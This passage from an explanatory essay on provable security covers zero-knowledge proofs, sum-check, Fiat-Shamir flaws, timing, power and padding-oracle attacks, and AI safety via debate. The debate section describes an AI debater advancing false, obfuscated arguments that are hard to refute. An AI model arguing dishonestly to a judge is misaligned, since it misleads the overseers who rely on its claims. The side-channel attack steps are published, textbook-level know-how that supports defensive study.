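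He imagines an attacker called Jenny who has solved one hard problem. She convinces the world that she has solved at least one problem in a set *B*, but doesn't say which. She can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a technique covered in the next section that convinces others of a claim without revealing anything else. Let δᵢ be the probability that people gave to a break of assumption *i* before her announcement. Afterwards, by Bayes' rule,

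Pr[*i* is broken | something in *B* is broken] ≥ δᵢ / Σ δ_ℓ,

where the sum runs over all the assumptions in *B*. The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of them is broken cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose *B* contains four assumptions and people had given each a 1 per cent chance of being broken. Each now has at least a 25 per cent chance, even though Jenny has solved only one problem and the other three may be as hard as ever. If the failure of any one assumption would cause a $1 billion loss, the expected loss from that assumption rises from $10 million to at least $250 million. The effect is smaller if *B* includes an assumption that people already distrusted. With prior chances of 1, 1, 1 and 10 per cent, the lower bound for each trusted assumption is only about 8 per cent.

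Doubt about a hardness assumption can by itself defeat the purpose of a signature. Suppose Bob signs a financial commitment with a scheme that relies on a lattice problem. Jenny can only factor, but she proves that she can either factor or solve the lattice problem, without revealing which. Bob can then deny that he signed, and a court cannot rule out a forgery. The lattice problem is still hard and the security proof is still correct, but a signature has to convince other people, and they no longer have good reason to trust the assumption.

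Wikström doesn't regard this as an objection to provable security, but concludes that designers should make more use of *combiners*, which include the hybrids that CIRG recommends. Jenny can cast doubt on these too, but less effectively. Suppose a scheme is secure if either of two assumptions holds, and she has broken a third. She proves that she has broken the first or the third, and also that she has broken the second or the third. If each assumption had an independent 1 per cent chance of being broken beforehand, her proofs raise the chance that both of the scheme's assumptions have failed from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. They also nearly reveal which assumption she has broken, since they make it 99 per cent likely to be the third.

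Events in late 2026 resembled this scenario, although nobody involved seems to have intended harm. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how, by 30 November, rumours of a break had become serious enough for Germany's information security office to examine claims about 2048-bit RSA. On 2 December the American agencies issued their warning about unnamed algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public.

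The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. They also offered no zero-knowledge proof, so outsiders have to rely on the word of the companies and of officials. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The companies said it does not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but users cannot tell which older systems it does affect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during the week.

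Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak systems before attackers learn the method. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. But secrecy also prevents everyone else from judging how urgently they need to move, or whether the older half of a hybrid still adds any protection.

A break can lower trust in other assumptions even when the attacker says exactly what she broke, because it is evidence of her ability. Suppose people think an attacker is 90 per cent likely to be ordinary and 10 per cent likely to be exceptional. An ordinary attacker has a 1 per cent chance of having broken any given assumption, and an exceptional one has a 50 per cent chance. People should then think there is about a 6 per cent chance that she has broken a particular assumption. If she publishes a break of one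 assumption, the chance that she has also broken a second rises to about 43 per cent. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, reasons in a similar way about AI. A week before the joint statement, he wrote that it would be astonishingly good luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

Published reports of failed attacks would support hardness assumptions. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked, which of them resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack by a model that has just broken something else is much better evidence of hardness than the absence of any reported attack, provided the company discloses how much effort went into the attempt.

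## How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A reduction protects users only while its hardness assumption holds. *Interactive proofs* need no such assumption, but they have a narrower purpose: checking a claim made by a prover with far more computing power than the verifier. The guarantee holds even if the prover can factor any number and has unlimited time.

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* claims that a statement is true. A *verifier*, who can run only efficient algorithms, asks questions that depend on random choices, then accepts or rejects. The system must have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover does. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced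 interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently presented a similar idea at the same conference.

The verifier's random choices are essential because a prover who could predict every question could write out all the answers beforehand. The verifier could then check no more than she can with an ordinary written proof.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With *n* variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, too many for the verifier to add up herself.

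Take a puzzle with three switches, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two rules: at least one of *x* and *y* must be on, and at least one of *x* and *z* must be on. The verifier wants to know how many of the eight settings satisfy both rules. If 1 means on and 0 means off, then *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the first rule holds and 0 when it fails. The polynomial

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(*x* + *z* − *xz*)

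therefore equals 1 for each setting that satisfies both rules, and its sum over the eight settings is the answer, 5. The parties do all their arithmetic modulo the prime 101. The numbers from 0 to 100 then form a *field*, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5. She adds up *g* over *y* and *z* only, which leaves a polynomial in *x*, and sends the result, *s*₁(*x*) = (*x* + 1)². The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 1 + 4 = 5. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and computes *s*₁(7) = 64.
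2. The prover now has to show that the sum over *y* and *z* is 64 when *x* = 7. She sends *s*₂(*y*) = 56 − 48*y*. The verifier checks that 56 + 8 = 64, picks *y* = 3 at random and gets −88, which is 13 modulo 101.
3. The prover sends *s*₃(*z*) = 24 + 66*z*. The verifier checks that 24 + 90 = 114, which is 13 modulo 101. She picks *z* = 5 and gets 354, which is 51.
4. The verifier computes *g*(7, 3, 5) herself. It is (−11) × (−23) = 253, which is also 51, so she accepts.

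The verifier can catch a lying prover by setting a switch to a value such as 7, which has no meaning in the puzzle. Suppose the prover claims that the answer is 6. She can't send the true *s*₁, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. She might instead send 39*x*² + 14*x* + 27, which passes the first check because its values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 80, and their sum is 6 modulo 101. But two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, and these agree only at 2 and 3. If the verifier picks 7, the false polynomial gives 16 and the true one gives 64. The prover then has to defend the false claim that a sum of four terms is 16. Unless she is lucky in a later round, her claim will still be false when the verifier checks it by computing *g* herself.

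For *n* variables, a degree of at most *d* in each variable and a field *F* with |*F*| elements, the chance of being lucky in one round is at most *d*/|*F*|. The verifier therefore accepts a false sum with probability at most

*nd* / |*F*|.

In the example this is 6/101, about 6 per cent. With 20 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, it is 60/2⁶¹, about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The sum has about a million terms, but the verifier reads only four numbers per round, 80 in all, and evaluates the polynomial once. More computing power doesn't improve a cheating prover's chances, because the verifier picks each random number after the prover has committed to a polynomial.

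Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists call this class *PSPACE*, and most believe it is far larger than the class of problems with short written proofs. An honest prover may still need exponential time to solve these problems. Engineers mostly use sum-check for computations that the prover can finish quickly. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) describes it as the key to the fastest SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly.

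### What the verifier has to control

The guarantee fails if the prover can predict the verifier's random numbers. Suppose the prover in the example knows that the verifier will pick 7 in the first round. She claims a sum of 6 and sends *x*² + 33*x* + 87. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is 64, the same as the true polynomial's. From then on she can answer honestly, and every check will succeed.

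The verifier also has to control the statement being proved. If she let the prover supply the value of *g*(7, 3, 5), a cheating prover would give whatever number passed the last check. If she let the prover translate the puzzle into a polynomial, the prover could leave out the second rule. Six settings satisfy the first rule alone, so the prover could give a valid proof that the answer is 6.

### Proving a fact without revealing the secret behind it

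A proof usually reveals more than the truth of the statement. For example, the obvious way to prove that a number isn't prime is to write down its factors. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match.

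If the bags were unequal, Alice could compensate by preparing one unequal pair, but Bob would leave that pair uninspected only one time in ten. If the bags are equal, he sees two equal totals but learns almost nothing about the bags from them, because he doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets before.

Such proofs could help rivals who need to prove a fact about their weapons but can't safely disclose the details. (Private information about strength is one of the standard explanations of war.) Arms inspectors face an acute form of this problem, because they have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. Earlier proposals relied on *information barriers*, electronic systems that measure the warhead and display only a red or green light. Neither side can fully trust such a system, because the host may have tampered with the electronics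 and the inspector may extract the measurements.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method in which nobody measures the secret. The inspector compares each item with a reference warhead, which she could choose from missiles on active duty. A beam of neutrons passes through the item into detectors, where it produces bubbles. The host has secretly preloaded each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total for a genuine warhead to an agreed number. If that number is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would add 400 bubbles to one detector and 700 to another, the host preloads 800 and 500. For a genuine warhead, the inspector then sees about 1,200 bubbles in both detectors, with the same random variation as if there had been no warhead in the beam.

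A dishonest host could preload detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors to use on the reference and which on the item under test. With one reference and one test item, a cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. In their simulations, the method revealed the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total in the test object. A mismatch also exposes information about the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

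Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. With a genuine copy, the counts in seven detectors varied randomly around the agreed total of 1,191, as they should. The method clearly exposed three of four fakes: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one missing a steel cube. The result was weaker for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would produce a deviation that large 1.3 per cent of the time, and the experimenters recommended repeated tests or a stricter criterion for such cases.

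They also calculated the risk for ten items, one of them the reference. The host's best strategy is to make the other nine items fake and supply nine matching preloads. The inspector then assigns all the preloads in the host's favour with probability 1/10. If the inspector misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. More rounds would reduce this probability.

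The physical version requires more assumptions than sum-check. The reference must be genuine, and any important difference between two warheads must show up at some angle and neutron energy. The host's secret is safe only if he prepares the preloads correctly and the inspector only counts bubbles. She could learn more, for instance, by measuring how radioactive the detectors had become. A perfect match also provides no evidence about warheads that the host never declared.

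The 2019 experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* used slower neutrons, which are sensitive to particular isotopes. The host hides the design by placing a filter unknown to the inspector in the beam. The inspector learns only the combined contents of the warhead and the filter, which give upper limits for the warhead alone. One or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make those limits too loose to be useful.

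### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the questions, because someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the two parties agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting the prover compute each question herself by hashing the statement and everything she has sent so far. In sum-check, a hash of *s*₁ would replace the verifier's random 7. The prover can then publish a single message that anyone can check, which is useful for blockchains, where thousands of computers have to verify the same computation.

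The order of events still protects the verifier, because the prover has to choose a polynomial before she can hash it. Some implementations have left the statement out of the hash, which lets a cheating prover learn the questions first and then pick a false statement to fit them.

A cheating prover can also retry in private. With degree 3 and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, each false first polynomial has at most a 3/2⁶¹ chance of producing a question that lets her pass. She needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ attempts, which would take nine days at a trillion hashes a second. Designers therefore use larger fields, even though this one would be large enough with a live verifier. The guarantee now also depends on the prover's computing power.

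The usual security proof for Fiat-Shamir treats the hash function as a random oracle. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this can fail for a standard proof system used in practice. The system is based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation one layer at a time using sum-check.

A simplified version shows how the attack works. Suppose a program has two outputs, *a* and *b*, and the prover claims that both are 0. To save time, the verifier picks a random *r* and checks only that

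(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* = 0.

If *a* and *b* aren't both 0, at most one value of *r* passes the check, so the check is sound as long as the outputs don't depend on *r*. With Fiat-Shamir, *r* comes from a public hash function, so the program can contain a copy of the function, compute *r*, and output *a* = −*r* and *b* = 1 − *r*. These are never both 0, but they always pass the check. For example, with *r* = 7 and arithmetic modulo 101, the outputs are 94 and 95, and −6 × 94 + 7 × 95 = 101, which counts as 0.

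The attack works for any choice of hash function. Khovratovich and his colleagues could also rewrite any program so that it still computed the same results, but they could prove that it had produced any output they chose. The security proof was correct, but it modelled the hash function as a random oracle, which has no code for a program to copy. The proof therefore did not cover programs that compute their own questions.

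Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green (2025), in *How to prove false statements part 2*, calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they sometimes inspire confidence in totally insecure schemes. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical breaks, because the circumstances are still highly contrived.

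Both views are reasonable, but for different uses. The attack requires a program that can evaluate the hash function, so it does not threaten ordinary signatures, which do not prove statements about programs. A verifier who writes the program herself is also much safer than a blockchain that accepts programs from strangers. But the standard defence of the random oracle model was that every scheme proved secure in the model but insecure with a real hash function had been designed to fail. GKR was not designed to fail, so that defence is now weaker for proofs about arbitrary computations.

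### Debate between AI systems

Sum-check works only on claims that can be written as polynomials, but people who supervise AI systems often have to judge less formal claims, such as whether a large piece of software works. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who won. For example, one system might write some code and the other might dispute the whole program, then one function, then one step. The judge may end up having to check only which version of a software library is installed.

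*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE when the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is efficient. Interactive proofs can settle the same problems, but debate replaces the verifier's random questions with an opponent who knows where the mistake is.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a mistake can be too hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA's security relies on that being too hard. If he guesses, and Alice divides the chosen range into ten again, he has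 to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. Alice can't find the factor either, but she can make the false claim without it. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after such arguments arose naturally in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

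1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then break that subclaim down in the same way.
4. At the bottom, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

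In the intermediate rounds, Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting how Bob's new probabilities will conflict with his previous one. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error recovers her earlier losses.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say with confidence that the original claim is false, since he knows that one of the ten subclaims is false.

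The main theorem uses a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. If the debate has *d* levels, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions. Against any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with moderately more computing power holds her average reward to

Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, honesty earns at least 1/256, while answering correctly half the time earns at most 1/512 + η. Bob therefore needs η below 1/512 to make honesty pay better. His work grows with 1/η², which is already more than 260,000. It also grows with *q* · 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so *q* has to stay small.

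The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy depends on two assumptions about the question. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. Overturning the majority would require reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is always wrong, and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of error but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical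 subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean.

If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers rather than reward wrong ones. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a suitable Bob. The proof shows that one of limited size exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers. The dispute over NMAC also concerned the difference between proving that something exists and showing how to obtain it. The guarantee for training also requires the debaters to reach a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice chooses her best strategy, given that Bob will respond as well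 as possible to it. Even then, Alice is right on most questions rather than all of them, and the judge's answers to the final subclaims have to be correct. Sum-check gives a much stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance of error for every false statement.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove one of these conditions. In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, the best choice whatever the other does. Their result still requires a condition related to stability. Experiments have so far tested less than the theory covers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests only whether debate helps a weaker judge identify correct answers more accurately, in subjects where the experimenters can check the answers.

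Debate also lacks the secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who stick to the task can still reveal private information through the transcript. Two rivals who used debate to settle a question about their weapons might get the right answer but reveal the weapons' design.

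## Attacks that the model left out

A security proof covers an adversary who sees only what the adversary model lists. A real device also takes time to run, draws power and gives off radiation, all of which can depend on the key. Information that leaks this way, or through error messages, forms a *side channel*. An attacker who uses one can recover a key even if the hardness assumption is true and the proof is correct. Koblitz and Menezes note that side channels have been important since at least the 1940s, but that nobody seriously tried to model them until the 2000s.

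### Timing a private key

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover a private key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. The main target was the step in ElGamal and RSA that raises a known number *y* to a secret power. The usual method goes through the binary digits of the exponent from left to right, squaring the running result at each digit and also multiplying by *y* if the digit is 1.

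In the toy group modulo 23, suppose the secret exponent is 5, which is 101 in binary, and *y* is 16. The running result is 16 after the first digit, 3 after the second and 6 after the third. The computer skips the multiplication when the digit is 0. The other multiplications take slightly different times, depending on the numbers involved.

An attacker who knows that the first digit is 1 can find the second as follows:

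1. She records many values of *y* and the total time the device took for each.
2. For each *y*, she computes the running result just before the possible multiplication, which is *y*² here.
3. She uses a copy of the same software to find how long it takes to multiply *y*² by *y*.
4. She subtracts that time from the device's total for the same *y*. If the remaining times vary less than the totals did, the device really performed the multiplication and the digit is 1. If they vary more, the digit is 0.
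5. She moves on to the next digit, using the same measurements.

Suppose each total is the sum of 100 independent multiplication times, each with a variance of 1, so the totals have a variance of 100. Subtracting the time of a multiplication that took place lowers the variance to 99, while subtracting the time of one that never happened adds unrelated variation and raises it to 101. The attacker can also detect her mistakes, because a wrong digit makes all her later intermediate results wrong, and no later guess reduces the variance.

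Kocher tested this timing attack on a 120 MHz computer with a 256-bit exponent. A full calculation took about 0.42 seconds and varied by only a few hundred microseconds. With 250 measurements, comparing variances picked the correct guess over a wrong one 88.5 per cent of the time. The attack needs only about four times as much computation as the victim does.

Some RSA software is open to a simpler attack because it begins by dividing the input by one of the secret primes, *p*, and keeping the remainder. In the software Kocher tested, this took 42.1 microseconds on average if the input was smaller than *p* and 73.9 if it was larger. An attacker who can choose inputs can therefore use the timings to repeatedly halve the range of possible values for *p*.

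None of this contradicts the ElGamal proof, because its security game doesn't let the adversary measure how long computations take. The reduction couldn't supply realistic timings anyway, since they depend on the secret exponent, which it doesn't have.

Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the attacker can average them out by taking more measurements. The number she needs grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a delay that makes the timings 100 times noisier raises the number from 1,000 to 10 million, which he considers too small a security margin.

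Kocher recommends *blinding*, which hides the input from the attacker. In the toy RSA system with modulus 33, public exponent 3 and private exponent 7, the receiver wants to decrypt 31. She picks a random number, say 5, and multiplies 31 by 5³, which gives 14 modulo 33. Still working modulo 33, she raises 14 to the seventh power to get 20, then divides by 5 to get the message, 4. The attacker knows 31 but not 14, and so can't compute the running results. Kocher concedes that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

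Timing can also make a harmless query dangerous. The usual definition of security for a message authentication code lets the adversary request tags but not ask whether a tag is valid. Koblitz and Menezes cite a proof that such questions would not help a forger, but the proof covers only the answers, not how long they take. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. A forger can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest to reject, and move on to the next byte. She has to try at most 4,096 values instead of up to 2¹²⁸, although she may have to repeat each measurement many times.

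### Measuring power

In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published attacks that use a chip's power consumption. On some smart cards, squaring and multiplying draw visibly different amounts of power. An attacker who sees the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply can read off the binary exponent 101 from a single recording.

Their more powerful method, *differential power analysis*, works even when noise hides the individual steps. Against DES, an older shared-key cipher with a 56-bit key, the attacker records the chip's power consumption during many encryptions. She then guesses six bits of the key and uses them to predict one bit that the chip computes in each encryption. She sorts the recordings into two groups by the predicted bit and averages each group. If her guess is right, the averages differ at the moment when the chip handles that bit; otherwise the sorting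 is close to random and the averages are nearly equal. Six bits have only 64 possible values, so she can test them all, and she can repeat this for eight separate pieces to get 48 bits of the key. She can find the other eight bits by trial.

Defences against one side channel can open another. A designer might make the chip perform a dummy multiplication whenever a key digit is 0, so that every digit looks the same. Koblitz and Menezes point out that an attacker who can disturb the chip, for instance with a voltage spike, can find the dummy steps, because only errors in real multiplications change the output.

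### Padding in TLS

The history of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, shows how designers can repair a model and still leave out something that matters. Early versions computed an authentication tag on each message, appended the tag, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted the result. They usually did so in a mode called *cipher block chaining* (CBC), in which the sender combines each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

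*C*ⱼ = *E*(*P*ⱼ ⊕ *C*ⱼ₋₁).

Here *P*ⱼ is a block of the padded message, *E* is the cipher, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting block. To decrypt, the receiver reverses the cipher on *C*ⱼ and combines the result with *C*ⱼ₋₁ using ⊕. An attacker who flips bits of *C*ⱼ₋₁ in transit therefore flips the same bits of the *P*ⱼ that the receiver recovers.

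Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, proved that authenticating and then encrypting is secure with CBC, and concluded that existing SSL implementations using CBC were safe. His theorem assumed that messages filled whole blocks, so there was no padding, and that each message had a fresh random starting block. TLS 1.0 padded its messages and used the last ciphertext block of each as the starting block of the next.

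The same paper warns that a small change can make a scheme insecure. Suppose the sender uses a one-time pad but first writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10. An attacker flips both bits of one encrypted pair. If the original bit was 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse, which still decodes to 1, so the receiver accepts the message. If it was 0, then 00 becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the message. The receiver's reaction reveals the bit, even though the cipher is perfectly secret and the message has an authentication tag. Krawczyk noted that people often encode messages before encrypting them, for padding and other reasons. He also showed that encrypting first and then authenticating the ciphertext is secure with any sound cipher and authentication code.

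In 2002 Serge Vaudenay found an attack on CBC padding. TLS requires the last bytes of a padded message to be 0, or 1 1, or 2 2 2, and so on. To find the last byte of the message in an encrypted block *C*, an attacker sends the server a random block followed by *C*, and varies the last byte of the random block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted message then most likely ends in 0, so her byte equals the last byte of *C* after the server reverses the cipher. If her byte is 75 and the original byte was XORed with 14 before encryption, the original byte was 75 ⊕ 14 = 69, the code for E. She then sets the last byte of her random block so that the message ends in 1, and varies the byte before it until the message ends in 1 1 and the server accepts it. Each byte takes at most 256 attempts.

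TLS seemed to resist this attack because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session after any error. In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues overcame both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. The server replied sooner when the padding was wrong, because it skipped checking the authentication tag. In their tests, the reply took an average of 21.6 milliseconds after a padding error and 23.6 after a tag error. The researchers widened the gap by sending the longest messages allowed.

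To deal with the broken sessions, Canvel and colleagues attacked a password that an email program resent each time it connected. Outlook Express checked each mail folder every five minutes, so having five folders produced 60 sessions an hour. The protocol errors did not seem to disrupt the program. For an eight-letter password from a dictionary of 712,786 words, they calculated that 166 sessions gave an even chance of success. A completely random block would need 4,239 sessions.

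Krawczyk's proof was still correct, but it covered neither the padding nor the server's reaction to bad padding. *The TLS Protocol* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006), which specified TLS 1.1, required the same error message for bad padding and a bad tag, and a fresh starting block for each message. It also recommended checking the tag even when the padding was wrong, as if there were no padding. Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged that this left a small difference in timing, but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

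In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a proof that included the padding, in *Tag Size Does Matter*. They found that when tags were shortened to 80 bits, which an extension to TLS allowed, an attacker could tell an encrypted YES from an encrypted NO. They proved that with longer tags, the scheme protected messages and, to some extent, hid their exact length. The proof assumed *uniform error reporting*, meaning that neither the content nor the timing of an error reveals its cause, and they warned that their results might not apply otherwise.

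Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that this assumption was false in practice. They used the timing difference that the TLS 1.1 standard had dismissed. The authentication code HMAC processes its input in chunks of 64 bytes, and some of the space goes to a length field and the hash function's padding. An input of up to 55 bytes takes four hash steps, and one of 56 to 119 bytes takes five. TLS adds 13 bytes of header information to each message before computing the HMAC, hence the attack's name.

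The attacker sends a message that decrypts to 64 bytes ending with the block she wants to read, altered by a mask she chose. With SHA-1 as the hash function, the server treats 20 of the bytes as a tag. The number of bytes it then authenticates depends on the padding it finds.

| End of the decrypted message | Bytes authenticated, including the header | Hash steps |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | 57 | 5 |
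| One byte of valid padding | 56 | 5 |
| Two or more bytes of valid padding | 55 or fewer | 4 |

The attacker tries masks until the server replies slightly sooner. The masked message then almost certainly ends in two bytes equal to 1, which gives her the last two bytes of the original block. Finding them takes at most 2¹⁶ masks, and each of the other 14 bytes takes at most 256 more.

The time saved is less than a microsecond, so the attacker has to repeat each test about 128 times from close to the server. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that recovering a block would take about eight million sessions and 64 hours in their set-up. Malicious code in the victim's browser could reduce this to about 8,000 sessions for each byte of a login cookie. DTLS, a variant of TLS for applications such as voice calls, was much more vulnerable because errors did not end the session and the attacker could send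 messages in bursts to magnify the delay. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) called the attack borderline practical against DTLS and more theoretical against ordinary TLS.

Every implementation that AlFardan and Paterson examined was vulnerable to some attack. They wrote that their results "relativize" the 2011 proof's applicability to practice but do not contradict the proof. Koblitz and Menezes interpret this to mean that the proof doesn't apply to practice. That fairly describes the software of 2013, but the proof had correctly identified the condition that implementers needed to meet. The people who judged the timing leak harmless had no theorem to support them. Another group independently noticed the same timing difference and dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

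Meeting the condition was difficult. AlFardan and Paterson's repair reduced the gap in one test from 2.5 microseconds to 0.32, and the more thorough repair in the widely used OpenSSL library took about 500 lines of new code. A later Trusted Firmware security note describes a variant in which an attacker on the same machine measures the tag calculation by observing the processor's cache.

The lasting solution was to change the design. *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)* (Gutmann, 2014) specified an option to encrypt first and then authenticate, the order that Krawczyk proved in 2001 to be secure for any sound components. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC and allows only ciphers with built-in authentication, such as AES-GCM, whose tag covers the ciphertext. The receiver can reject an altered message before examining its contents,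 so padding errors no longer give the attacker any information. Implementers still have to compute and compare the tag without leaking secrets.

### A division in ML-KEM

New schemes can have the same problem. *KyberSlash*, published in 2025 by Daniel Bernstein, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, describes two timing leaks in Kyber, the lattice scheme that NIST standardised as ML-KEM. The leaks were in several implementations, including the designers' own reference code.

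The receiver recovers each bit of the message from a number *t* between 0 and 3,328. The bit is 0 if *t* is close to 0 or 3,329, and 1 if *t* is close to the middle of the range. To round *t*, the code doubled it, added 1,664, divided by 3,329 and dropped the fraction. The bit was 1 if the result was odd and 0 if it was even. For example, *t* = 1,700 gives 5,064 ÷ 3,329, which rounds down to 1, while *t* = 100 gives 1,864 ÷ 3,329, which rounds down to 0.

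Some processors take longer to divide certain numbers than others. The number being divided here, *t*, depends on the private key and the ciphertext, so an attacker who sends ciphertexts of her choice and measures the response times can gradually work out the key. Bernstein and colleagues recovered keys this way in a few hours on two common processors. Using the other leak, from a similar division elsewhere in the code, they recovered keys in minutes.

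ML-KEM has a proof of security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, but some libraries that implement it leaked secret information through the time their divisions took. Neither the proof nor the lattice problem was at fault. Even an expert reading the source code might have missed the leak, because compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which takes constant time on most processors, but with some settings they keep the division. The maintainers of the affected libraries removed the divisions from their code.

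### A proof of a different Bluetooth protocol

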